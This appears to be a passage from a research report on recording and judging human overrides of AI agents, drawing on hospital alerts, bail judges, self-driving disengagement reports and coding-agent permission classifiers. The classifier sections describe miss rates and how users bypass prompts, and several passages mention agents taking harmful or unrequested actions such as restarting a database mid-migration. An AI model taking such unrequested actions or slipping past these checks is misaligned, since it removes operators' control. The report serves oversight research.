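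*SWE-WhatIf* treats late facts differently in its main test, which uses 89 recorded sessions. A model first lists everything that got in the way of the result the user wanted, including facts that were needed from the start but arrived late. It then writes instructions for avoiding a problem only if the agent contributed to it. This approach would suit override logs well because it separates the effect of a missing fact from whether the agent was at fault.

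The definition of pushback can change its measured rate considerably. Suppose a team reads 200 messages that engineers sent after an agent's turn. In 60 of them, the engineer objects to a mistake. Another 30 only supply a fact, which the agent could have looked up in 10 cases, and the remaining 110 are ordinary next steps. Under the *SWE-chat* definition, 90 messages (45%) are pushback, compared with at most 70 (35%) under the *SWE-WhatIf* definition. The 10-point gap consists of messages that even a better agent would have needed, so a team trying to improve its agent should know how large it is.

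Separating these messages is difficult because the annotator must know which files, servers and calendars the agent could reach at the time. Models also make mistakes at this. In Tang and colleagues' study, a model's first pass through the sessions extracted 29,896 supposed breakdowns, and a second pass discarded 46% of them. One recurring error was attributing breakdowns to the agent based on details that weren't in the log, such as the contents of project files that were only mentioned in the conversation.

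### Private knowledge or added error

Operators who override a system may have information the system lacks, or they may only think they do. Researchers have tested whether they do, using older systems whose results could be measured. Most of those systems gave recommendations or instructions rather than acting on their own, so the findings apply only indirectly to agents.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha report an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose managers could override a data-driven tool. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions. But the managers did better than the tool for products in their growth stage and worse for mature and declining ones, probably because newer products have little sales history for the tool to use, while managers may have heard about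 demand from customers or suppliers.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, supports the same conclusion. Managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding them when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but they could also make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. The summary gives no figures, so its support is modest.

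*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from the packing algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that these departures increased packing time overall. Sometimes the workers knew more than the algorithm and had a better solution, and sometimes they were unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. A log might show only a larger box in either case.

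The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions in advance. In a randomised experiment, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and their average packing time fell by 4.5%. Alibaba could therefore reduce overrides without asking each packer for a reason. However, the fall doesn't show how many of the original overrides had used private knowledge, because the new algorithm anticipated overrides whether or not they used such knowledge.

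In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline staff use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate a report about a child. A technical fault caused the software to display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence of private knowledge, because the staff must have relied on something other than the score. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed workers in the county, who described using details of a case that the score left out. The workers also described pressure from their organisation, so not every decision to follow or override the score reflected what they knew about the family.

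The results for bail judges are much less favourable. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. Their methods account for outcomes that can't always be observed, such as whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most made decisions no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

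A survey in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* suggests that the successful judges focused on facts the algorithm didn't consider, such as substance abuse and the ability to pay bail. The less successful judges appeared to give more weight to demographic factors, including race. The judges' decisions were consistent with their answers, since the less successful judges were more likely to set money bail and the successful ones to attach conditions such as drug treatment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, calls the evidence suggestive because the study included only 62 judges (the successful 10% would be about six people).

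Two judges could truthfully choose a code such as "information not in the score", one because of a defendant's drug problem and the other because of a defendant's race, and the code would hide this difference.

Schechtman and colleagues found that five kinds of action that college advisers logged were related to students' later results, after controlling for the data available to an algorithm. They estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on context that an algorithm would lack.

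Schechtman and colleagues show that observational data alone cannot prove that advisers used private knowledge well. If they tested each of the 20 actions once at the usual 5% level, about one would pass by chance. They also did not have the risk predictions that the advisers saw, so they could not tell which actions went against the software. The study is better evidence that people use outside knowledge than that they are right to override a system.

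These studies are a good reason not to treat an override as proof that the operator knew better, even though an engineer who stops one restart has no track record comparable to that of a judge with hundreds of cases. A reviewer cannot check an entry that reads "I know this system", but can check "customer 88 is migrating data until about 17:00" against the database's records.

### Whether a longer list would help

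A longer list of codes could preserve some of the missing context, because the same kinds of fact recur even when the details differ. Nobody could have listed customer 88's migration in advance, but a database team could easily predict that other work would sometimes be in progress and include a code for it. If that code applied to 12 of the invented team's 40 overrides in a month, the team would have a strong reason to make the agent check for running jobs before every restart.

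The opposing view is that some context arises only during the work, so nobody can list it beforehand. *SWE-WhatIf* gives a rough idea of how common this is. Its software identified 491 separate outcomes or pieces of information that users wanted across the 89 sessions, and users' requests for 291 of them (59%) depended on some condition. Of the 230 conditions, 137 were just a matter of order, such as wanting a test once a feature was finished. The other 93 depended on a situation that came up or on something the agent reported.

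Those figures probably overstate how often people's wishes develop during a task, because the researchers chose only sessions with pushback. A broad code such as "new information during the task" would still cover many of the 93 conditions, but a developer reading it wouldn't learn what the information was.

A more serious problem is that teams usually build their lists of reason codes from past overrides. The retail experiment suggests that people's knowledge is most valuable where there is little history to learn from. If the same is true of agents, the overrides most worth understanding may be those that fit no existing code. A team that reads its "other" entries only when it revises the list could miss them for months.

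A longer list of causes also would not help annotators who can't see the facts needed to choose among them. Tang and colleagues' two annotators chose the same cause for only 65% of cases, the lowest agreement among the six fields they coded. Codes are therefore better suited to recording the kind of fact involved, and the log needs some other way to preserve the fact itself.

### Four ways to preserve the context

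A free-text field is the simplest option. Most of the text that physicians entered at the Saudi hospitals was meaningless, but the Georgia State advisers wrote roughly one optional comment for every three meetings, and researchers could learn a lot from them. The wording of the question matters. Someone asked "Why did you stop the agent?" may just answer "unsafe", but is more likely to mention the migration if asked "What made this the wrong time or place for the action?"

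A snapshot saves what the operator could see at the time, such as the agent's message, the alerts on the dashboard and the list of running queries. Software can take it automatically, even when the operator has no time to write. Tang and colleagues recommend saving snapshots of a project's state because the conversation alone often shows a failure without its cause.

The user study in *SWE-WhatIf* shows how much a transcript can leave out. The participants' recordings did not include their code repositories, so the researchers rebuilt what they could from files the agent had read or written. The rebuilt versions had no installed dependencies, network access or running services. For the database restart, most of the evidence would be in the running services. Even a snapshot would miss a phone call, and it would show what was on the screen but not whether the operator had read it.

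A third option is a separate field for what the agent did not know. It could record the fact, how the operator knew it, whether the agent could have found it, and when it will stop being true. Recording whether the agent could have found the fact would let an analyst calculate pushback under either of the two definitions from the same log. Recording when the fact will stop being true would help developers avoid treating a temporary exception as a rule.

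No one seems to have published a test of such a field with AI agents. Operators may not know which systems the agent could reach, so a developer should probably complete the third part. The form also needs a "nothing" option for cases such as an engineer stopping the agent because of a bad experience the week before.

Follow-up interviews are the best way to learn about conventions, authority and past experience, because operators may not think of these as reasons until someone asks. Guo and colleagues learned about preferences, such as the toothpaste brand, from participants' own accounts. But people can construct a neat explanation afterward, so an interviewer should compare what they say with what they did, as researchers did with the bail judges.

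The table applies the four remedies to the restart. The answers, including the interview's new details, are invented.

| Remedy | What it could preserve | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Customer migration running, leave it until 5" | How the engineer knew, and whether the agent could have checked |
| Snapshot at 14:05 | The migration among the running queries, and the agent's one-line announcement | The phone agreement and the expected end of the migration |
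| "What the agent did not know" | Migration time agreed by phone, valid until the migration ends. The agent could have seen the migration but not the agreement | The team's habits, and the engineer's earlier experience with the agent |
| Interview | The team arranges all migrations by phone and never writes them down. The agent restarted the wrong database last month, so the engineer was watching closely | Exact times, which the engineer may not remember |

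The snapshot and the dedicated field would probably be enough for most overrides. The team could save interviews for those that a colleague can't explain from the log entry. Suppose a colleague reads all 40 entries from one month and understands 35 of them. A 15-minute interview about each of the other five would take two and a half hours of staff time, counting both people. If three of the five involved unwritten phone agreements, the team could start recording those agreements where the agent and other engineers can see them.

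## Judging whether an override was right

Reviewers can't determine from a log entry alone whether the engineer was right to stop the restart, even if the entry preserves all the local context. They must make three separate judgments, each of which needs different evidence.

| Judgment | Evidence needed | The invented restart |
|---|---|---|
| Was the override reasonable, given what the operator knew? | What the operator saw and knew at the time | Probably yes, because of the phone agreement |
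| Did it lead to a better result? | What would have happened otherwise | Unknown, because the restart never finished |
| Was the stated reason true? | Evidence from someone or something other than the operator | Partly confirmed: the database shows the migration, but nothing written shows the call |

An engineer might stop a restart for a sensible reason and still make things worse, or prevent real damage while giving a false reason.

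### Why an override does not prove that the agent erred

Sometimes the transcript shows an obvious mistake. In one *SWE-chat* session, a user asked the agent to update a README file (a project's introductory notes), but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

The restart is harder to judge because the agent and the engineer had different information. If the migration had not been due to start until 14:10, the agent would have had good reason to restart a slow database, and the engineer would have had good reason to stop the restart. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, makes a similar point about hospital alerts. A clinician who overrides an alert may know of an exception or be dismissing a duplicate, so the override alone is not evidence of unsafe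 care.

Reviewers should therefore judge the agent's action and the operator's response separately, as *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) did for medication alerts. That study also counted an alert as overridden if the physician at first complied but prescribed the same drug again within 48 hours. Later behaviour can be just as informative when operators override agents. If the engineer ran the same restart at 17:00, they had probably objected to the timing.

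### The outcome nobody sees

Once the engineer has halted the restart, nobody can observe what it would have done to the migration. Some users in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* took control early to prevent mistakes, especially ones they could not undo. If such a user succeeds, the record contains no mistake, but it would also contain none if the agent had been about to act correctly.

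The migration finished at 16:20, but that doesn't show whether the override was right either, because the migration might have survived the restart. Hospital reviewers have slightly more evidence. A physician who overrides a drug alert prescribes the drug, so reviewers can look for harm to the patient, but they still can't see how the patient would have done on another drug.

The restarts that engineers stopped could have been much riskier than the ones nobody stopped, because engineers would have picked out the ones that looked dangerous. Suppose the invented agent completed 40 restarts and one of them damaged data. That 2.5% rate could be far too low for the stopped restarts. A fairer comparison would use only restarts that ran during other migrations, but there may be very few of those.

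### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

People who know how a case ended tend to judge the decision by its result, which psychologists call outcome bias. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave six invented cases to 62 doctors who supervise trainees in the Netherlands. In each case, the trainee settled on one diagnosis without testing for another, for example by treating pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lung. Each supervisor read three cases in which the patient recovered and three in which the patient was harmed, with the endings assigned to cases at random.

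The trainees scored an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so on average the same decision passed after a good outcome and failed after a bad one.

About 97% of the supervisors' written comments were about the trainee's reasoning process, not the outcome. Asking reviewers to focus on the process is therefore unlikely to remove the bias, so hiding the outcome from them is safer.

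The bias also affects blame. In *Investigators are human too*, a study of judgments about patient safety incidents, participants held staff more responsible when the outcome was more severe. If the invented migration had failed at 15:00 for an unrelated reason, colleagues might have criticised the engineer for a decision they would otherwise have praised.

### Hospital reviews of overrides

Hospital researchers have been judging overrides for much longer than AI agent researchers have. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined warnings about drug interactions at 36 US primary care practices between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers overrode about 60% of the warnings. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, 496 in total. They judged 338 appropriate and 158 (32%) inappropriate, mostly because the two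 drugs were too dangerous to combine.

The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", which prescribers chose for 218 overrides (43.9%). A pharmacist then checked the charts for the 121 of these that had passed the first review. Prescribers had ordered the recommended test on time for only 43 of them (35.5%). The deadlines ranged from three days to 12 weeks, depending on the test, and some patients may have had tests elsewhere that their charts didn't show.

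Some override reasons are promises, such as when a prescriber says they will order a test. If the prescriber meant to order it and forgot, the reason wasn't false, but only a later check can show whether they kept the promise. Promises remain common in newer systems. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), promises to repeat a measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient made up 650 of 742 overrides (88%). An engineer who stops an agent and writes "will restart manually tonight" makes the same kind of promise, and the server's log can confirm whether the restart happened.

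The stated reason also seems to have influenced whether Slight and colleagues judged an override appropriate. Their counts imply that they judged 97 of the 218 "will monitor" overrides inappropriate, but none of the 78 marked "patient has already tolerated combination" and none of the 80 marked "other" without an explanation. Overrides with those last two reasons apparently went straight to the chart review, which did not support the claim of earlier tolerance in 15 of the 78 cases. A prescriber could therefore have got a better verdict by clicking a reason at random. Reviewers of agent overrides can avoid this problem by working from the facts the operator had, without seeing the operator's reason code.

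Written criteria can make such judgments very consistent. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied warnings about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. Six clinicians wrote criteria in three steps:

1. Check how the patient's kidney function had changed over the previous six months.
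2. Look in the notes, medical history and laboratory results for evidence of the prescriber's stated reason.
3. Check whether the prescriber had tried a substitute drug or adjusted the treatment.

The clinicians revised the criteria until they agreed on more than 90% of a sample of 50 overrides. Two reviewers then applied the criteria to 289 overrides and judged only 85 (29.4%) appropriate, with a kappa of 0.93 for agreement between them.

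The reviewers, who did not know how often each prescriber overrode warnings, judged 28.4% of overrides appropriate among the most frequent overriders, close to the 31.6% among the rest. The second group had only ten prescribers, and they too overrode most warnings. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an engineer who often overrides an agent does so carelessly.

Two reviewers can agree on almost every case and still use poor criteria. In the hospital studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed in 2020, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall, and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions alone. Part of this range reflects real differences between hospitals and alerts, but differences in criteria and sampling probably explain much of it too.

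Nanji and colleagues (2014) judged 12% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 68% in a 2013 study. Both studies covered US outpatients from January 2009 to December 2011, shared several authors and found that prescribers overrode about 60% of warnings, so they probably drew on the same alerts. The reviewers in the 2014 study agreed well (kappa 0.89), so carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap.

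Poly and colleagues also describe an intensive care study that compared reviewers' verdicts with patients' outcomes. There were 16.5 actual or potential harmful drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The verdicts were related to harm, but most inappropriate overrides had no such event. If the reviewers knew about the harm when they judged the overrides, outcome bias could explain part of the difference.

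### Blind review of the database restart

In a blind review, a colleague judges a decision using only the information the operator had at the time. The colleague shouldn't know the outcome, the operator's name or what the operator decided. The cases should include actions that operators allowed, because otherwise the colleague could guess that operators had stopped every action.

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses a similar separation to train a small model that supervises coding agents. A model given each session's outcome judged the agent's actions, and the small model learned to make the same judgments from only the session so far and the proposed action. With its help, one coding agent solved 44% of test tasks, up from 30%. This suggests at least some useful interventions can be recognised without hindsight, although people did not make the interventions in this test.

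An operator may know things that were not on the screen. Suppose a company gives the 14:05 case to 20 engineers from other teams. All 20 see the slow response times, the agent's message "Restarting orders database: slow responses" and the rule that allows restarts without a prompt. Ten also read that the engineer on call had agreed by phone that a customer would migrate data into the database at that time. Each reviewer has ten seconds to decide what to do.

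| Reviewer's choice | Without the phone agreement | With the phone agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the restart | 3 | 9 |
| Let it continue | 6 | 0 |
| Cannot tell | 1 | 1 |

Almost every reviewer who knew about the agreement would have done the same as the engineer, but if the record omits it, the company might conclude that the engineer overreacted. A company that finds many unreasonable overrides should therefore first check whether its records are complete.

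If the company added the list of running queries to both files, more reviewers would probably stop the restart, because the migration is on that list. But the engineer had not seen the list at 14:05, and the agent could have looked it up. The list therefore belongs in a review of the agent's action but not the engineer's.

Blind reviewers also assume that the account of the phone agreement is true, so someone else has to check it, for example by asking the customer. If the customer remembers agreeing to the following day, the stated reason was wrong, but the stop may still have been reasonable if the engineer misheard. If the engineer invented the call afterwards, the company should rely on the verdict of the ten reviewers who did not read about the call.

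### Running the stopped action in a copy

Blind review can't show what the restart would have done. For that, a company can run the stopped action in a copy of the system. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated online shop where agents issue refunds, send emails and adjust stock. Their software restores the exact state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action and lets the same agent continue five times. It then repeats the process with the original action:

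effect of the override = success rate with the override − success rate with the original action

In one failed run, the agent had not sent a customer the correct email. When a model supplied a better email, the agent completed the task in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email, so the intervention raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. Another model changed the refund made one step earlier. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund, so this intervention lowered the success rate by 60 points.

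The original action has to be rerun because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis restarted 62 failed runs from random steps without changing the agent's action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this comparison, an override would get credit for successes that would have happened anyway.

Five models were also tested as live supervisors, which could replace one irreversible action per run without knowing how the run would end. Across the 25 runs that would have succeeded without intervention, each supervisor intervened between one and eight times. These unnecessary interventions did almost no damage, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. Justified interventions don't always help, however. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 runs that were going to fail but raised the success rate by only 30.6 percentage points.

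When GPT-6.1 Sol was given the same 62 runs in full and told they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks. Even so, a reviewer with the complete record shouldn't expect an operator to have found the best correction in seconds. The test included only models, so it doesn't show how well people would supervise.

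In the invented example, the company could estimate the risk of the 14:05 restart by testing it on a copy of the database. Suppose it runs the restart 20 times and loses some of the customer's data in three of the runs. In 20 runs without the restart, it loses nothing, but the database stays slow until the migration ends. The estimated risk of losing data is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 38%. If the true risk is 15%, a test of only five runs would have a 44% chance of showing no loss (0.85⁵). The company must still decide whether avoiding that risk was worth more than two hours of slow responses.

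Real systems are harder to copy than a simulated shop. The copy would need the running queries and customer traffic that the real database had at 14:05, and often nobody will have saved them. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for agents, includes a template for describing how a recorded run might have gone differently. It labels the alternative "executed", "validated" or only "estimated", and allows "indeterminate" as an outcome. Override logs could use the same labels so that nobody later mistakes an estimate for a test result.

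### What SWE-WhatIf's replays show

Replaying a conversation with a new agent requires a simulated user, because the real user's replies may not fit what the new agent does. *SWE-WhatIf* builds a simulated user from each recorded session, based on what the real user wanted, what they accepted or rejected, and when each request came up.

To test whether these simulated users respond sensibly, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with two versions of the same agent. They told one version to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. Each version ran twice per session, giving four comparisons for each session. A replay scored higher the more of the user's goals the agent met and the fewer messages the simulated user had to send.

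The agent that avoided the actions won 52 sessions, lost 23 and tied 14, a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted as half a win. With three other kinds of simulated user, its win rate was between 50.6% and 55.6%, which could be due to chance. The result therefore depends on how well the simulated user adapts to a new agent, which is what the researchers wanted to measure.

The replays show that an agent can use people's objections to give them what they asked for with less steering, but not that the objections were right. The goals come from the user's own requests, and the instructions for writing them exclude any step that the user refused. An agent would therefore lose no points for skipping a security check that the user had wrongly refused. The simulated user also tends to object to the same actions as the real one, so an agent that repeats those actions needs more messages and gets a lower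 score.

Some of the advantage may also come from the instructions, which often told the agent what to do instead. For example, one agent had committed every prepared change without asking. The improved version had to inspect the changes first and confirm with the user which ones to commit.

The 23 losses also do not show that those users were wrong. In about half of the replays the researchers checked for errors, the simulated user asked for work the real user had never requested, which could have affected the scores.

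If the company replayed the database session this way, "do not restart before 17:00" would become one of the goals. An agent that waited would score better even if restarting earlier would have been harmless. To test whether the engineer was right, the company would need a measure the engineer did not set, such as how much of the customer's data survives when the restart runs in a copy.

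## Acting on override records, and comparing them between companies

When engineers keep stopping an agent for the same reason, the company can change what the agent may do without asking, give it the information it lacked, or train a model on the interventions. Makers of coding agents have automated most approvals, which leaves fewer human decisions to learn from. Comparing override records between companies is even harder, as California found with self-driving cars.

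### Changing the rules and the agent's information

In the invented example, rule 17 allowed the agent to restart databases without a prompt. The company could now require a prompt for every restart, but most of the prompts would be for harmless restarts. Suppose the agent proposed 60 restarts last year, nine of them while other work was running, including the three that engineers stopped. Requiring a prompt only when other work is running would have produced nine prompts instead of 60 and still covered all three stops. The company can calculate this before changing the rule, provided its log shows what was running at the time of each proposed restart.

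That rule would not have helped if the customer's migration had been due to start at 14:10. The agent would then have needed a calendar of planned migrations and an instruction to check it.

Where software approves the agent's actions, the company can also adjust that software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three things a customer can edit: which systems the classifier trusts, which kinds of action it blocks, and which exceptions it allows. The database team could add restarts during a migration to the blocked actions. However, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it wouldn't see the list of running queries, which is a tool result. Anthropic removes tool results partly so that hostile text in a file can't mislead the classifier. It has since let the classifier see the state of a code repository before commands that could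 discard unsaved work. For a database, a team would probably need a hook that looks up the running queries.

A new rule needs testing on actions it should allow as well as on those it should stop. Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* how Cursor did this for its own classifier. Cursor took about 12 hours of staff sessions, removed repeated actions and labelled the remaining 6,122. It then invented dangerous cases, such as an agent reading passwords, because real ones were too rare. It also ran the same case several times. When the results were inconsistent, such as six allowed and four blocked, the written policy was usually too vague. Whenever Cursor changed the policy's categories, it had to relabel the test cases to avoid testing the new classifier against the old policy.

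### From human approval to automated review

Before automated review, Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's earlier engineering article, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. The higher figure could mean that the agent proposed fewer bad actions or that users paid less attention, and the approval rate alone can't show which.

Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its individual actions, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another design. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

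Testers' attention also fell during a session. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that it would have allowed.

The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. In the test described in the engineering article, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.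 The classifier mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but points out that 11% of the dangerous test commands would still have run. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, such as the restart in the invented example.

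Cursor made automated review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report that 7% of chats now contain an interruption, and contrast this with the earlier settings of some business customers, which blocked about 40% of actions. The reduction may be large, but these percentages don't measure it, because one counts chats and the other counts actions. If a classifier blocked 4% of reviewed actions at random, a chat with ten such actions would have about a one in three chance of containing a block. Many blocks also never reach the user, because the classifier gives the agent its reason for the block and the agent tries something safer.

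### What remains of the override record

Automated review changes both how many actions people see and which ones. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the remaining prompts come from sessions with unusually many blocked actions.

Suppose a team's agent used to produce 1,000 permission prompts a month, and engineers refused 30 of them. After the switch, the classifier blocks 40 of the same 1,000 actions. The agent finds another route in 35 cases, and the other five reach an engineer, who refuses three. The number of refusals has fallen by 90% and the refusal rate has risen from 3% to 60%, although the agent has not changed.

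The loss also affects the classifier. Some of Anthropic's 52 test cases came from actions that employees denied at a prompt, and others from actions that someone flagged afterwards. Auto mode is now the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic, so employees will deny fewer actions. A dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows will enter the test set only if someone notices it later, so misses that do little visible damage are the least likely to lead to improvements in the classifier.

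A company can replace some of the lost evidence by having people review a random sample of the classifier's decisions away from their own work. Because dangerous actions are rare, most of the sample should come from actions that changed a live system. The company should log these reviews separately from overrides, since the reviewer did not stop anything.

Classifier blocks should have their own reason codes too, because they can show the team how the agent behaves even when no engineer is involved. For example, the codes might show that the classifier blocked 15 restarts in a month because the user never asked for one.

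### Predicting when people will step in

Developers can also use records of past interventions to train a model that predicts the next one, so that an agent asks only when the user would probably want to step in. Guo and colleagues did this with CowCorpus. For each action the web agent proposed, their model took the task so far and the current page as input and predicted whether the user would intervene.

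They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4–63.4% over the untrained models. These are percentage points. One model rose from 23.9% to 85.3% and the other from 18.3% to 81.7%. A program that always predicted "no intervention" would also have scored 85.3%, because users left about six in seven steps alone.

Guo and colleagues therefore also used other measures. One is the F1 score for interventions, which combines the share of real interventions the model predicted with the share of its predicted interventions that were real. A perfect model scores 1. The better of their two models scored 0.302, and asking the user at every step scored 0.257. On their timing measure, which penalises early false alarms, the same model scored 0.303, compared with 0.293 for Claude 4 Sonnet without any training on the data. The test set contained only about 37 interventions, so differences this small could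 be due to chance.

The researchers then built the model into a browser extension and asked 16 people to use it. Ratings averaged 36.8% higher than for the earlier version across six survey questions about matters such as effort, control and speed. Both versions used the same agent to carry out the tasks, so better timing of the questions to users is a plausible cause. But only four of the 16 had used the earlier version. The researchers compared the other 12 people's ratings with different people's ratings of the earlier version.

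A model trained this way learns when people intervened, which is not always when they should have. If users in the training data missed an error, the model learns to predict no intervention in similar cases. Guo and colleagues excluded users who never intervened because their data gave the model nothing to learn. A company that trained such a model on its engineers' records would have the same problem with its least attentive engineers, and would benefit from adding cases that reviewers had judged independently.

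### What bank supervisors expect

Banks have had official advice on override records for much longer than makers of AI agents have. Bank staff override a model when they set aside or change its output, for example by approving a loan to someone with a low credit score. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance telling banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides, and to track and analyse how the overrides performed. They advised that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, were often a sign that the model needed revision.

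This rule becomes useful when reviewers look at results as well as reasons. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have rejected, and 4% of them fail to repay. If 5% of the applicants the model accepted fail to repay, the model is probably too strict. A bank can make this comparison because it went ahead with the overridden loans, but a team that stops an agent doesn't see how the stopped action would have turned out.

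The rule is no longer in force, because three US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists override analysis among the topics that the new version no longer covers in detail. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), does not mention overrides. It still recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and a bank could study its overrides as part of that. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

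It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. A US bank that uses an agent to handle payments must decide under its general risk policies whether to analyse overrides. According to Orrick, the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, so more specific advice may follow.

Other countries have kept stricter rules. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires banks to document and justify overrides and have them approved at the right level. The teams that develop and check a model must find out whether weaknesses in the model caused the overrides, and the results go to senior management and the board. The approval requirement suits a loan decision but not an emergency stop.

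### California's disengagement reports

California ran the longest public test of whether outsiders can compare companies by their overrides. Under its 2018 rules, every company testing self-driving cars on public roads had to report each year how many miles its cars had driven in self-driving mode, when that mode had to be disengaged, and why. Anyone could divide the miles by the disengagements and rank the companies.

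The ranking depended on what each company counted. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement was a deactivation of the self-driving mode after the technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For cars without a driver, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old reporting duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

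The difference between these definitions can change how companies rank. Suppose a company's test drivers take control 50 times in 30,000 miles. Five takeovers follow a technical failure, ten are necessary for safety, and 35 are routine, such as parking the car at the end of a shift. The company has one disengagement every 2,000 miles under the narrow definition, which excludes the routine takeovers, and one every 600 miles under the broad definition, which counts all 50.

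Even the narrow definition leaves room for judgement. A driver who takes over because a cyclist wobbles will never know whether the car would have left enough space. One company might report the takeover as necessary for safety, while another might call it a precaution and leave it out.

Where and how a company tested also affected its position. A car on a quiet suburban road gives its driver fewer reasons to take over than one in a city centre. Cars with nobody at the wheel made the figures even harder to compare, and in the year to November 2025 they drove nearly half of California's test miles, which totalled more than 9 million. If a company has 100 disengagements in a million miles with test drivers, its rate is one every 10,000 miles. If it then adds a million miles without drivers and reports five more disengagements, the combined rate is about one every 19,000 miles, although the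 cars with drivers are no better than before.

The companies that had progressed furthest could also drop out of the comparison, because they had to report disengagements only when operating under a testing permit, not in commercial service. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in the state.

The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (December 2025) summarises companies' other objections to the reports. The companies saw no link between disengagements and safety, and said that comparing collision rates with those of human drivers was a more direct measure. They also said that reporting routine deactivations was a burden.

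The industry argued that disengagements were mostly routine, but also that disengagements, system failures and cars stuck in traffic were all essentially the same event, a car bringing itself to a safe stop. If most disengagements were routine, they can't mostly have been safe stops by the car. This conflict may have arisen because the comments came from many companies, but the department accepted the conclusion without publishing an analysis of the reports in either statement.

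In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car's self-driving system shut itself off, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to rounding errors that the software had misread as a wrong location. A count of disengagements would not have distinguished this shutdown from any other, which supports the companies' view that the total is not very informative but also shows why the individual entries were worth reading.

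### What the 2026 rules changed

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that ended disengagement reports. The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists the new measures but doesn't mention the end of these reports. The Assembly's paper and the final statement of reasons both state it explicitly. Some of the new provisions took effect at once, and others follow in stages.

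| Report | What a company must report | Does it record a human intervention? |
|---|---|---|
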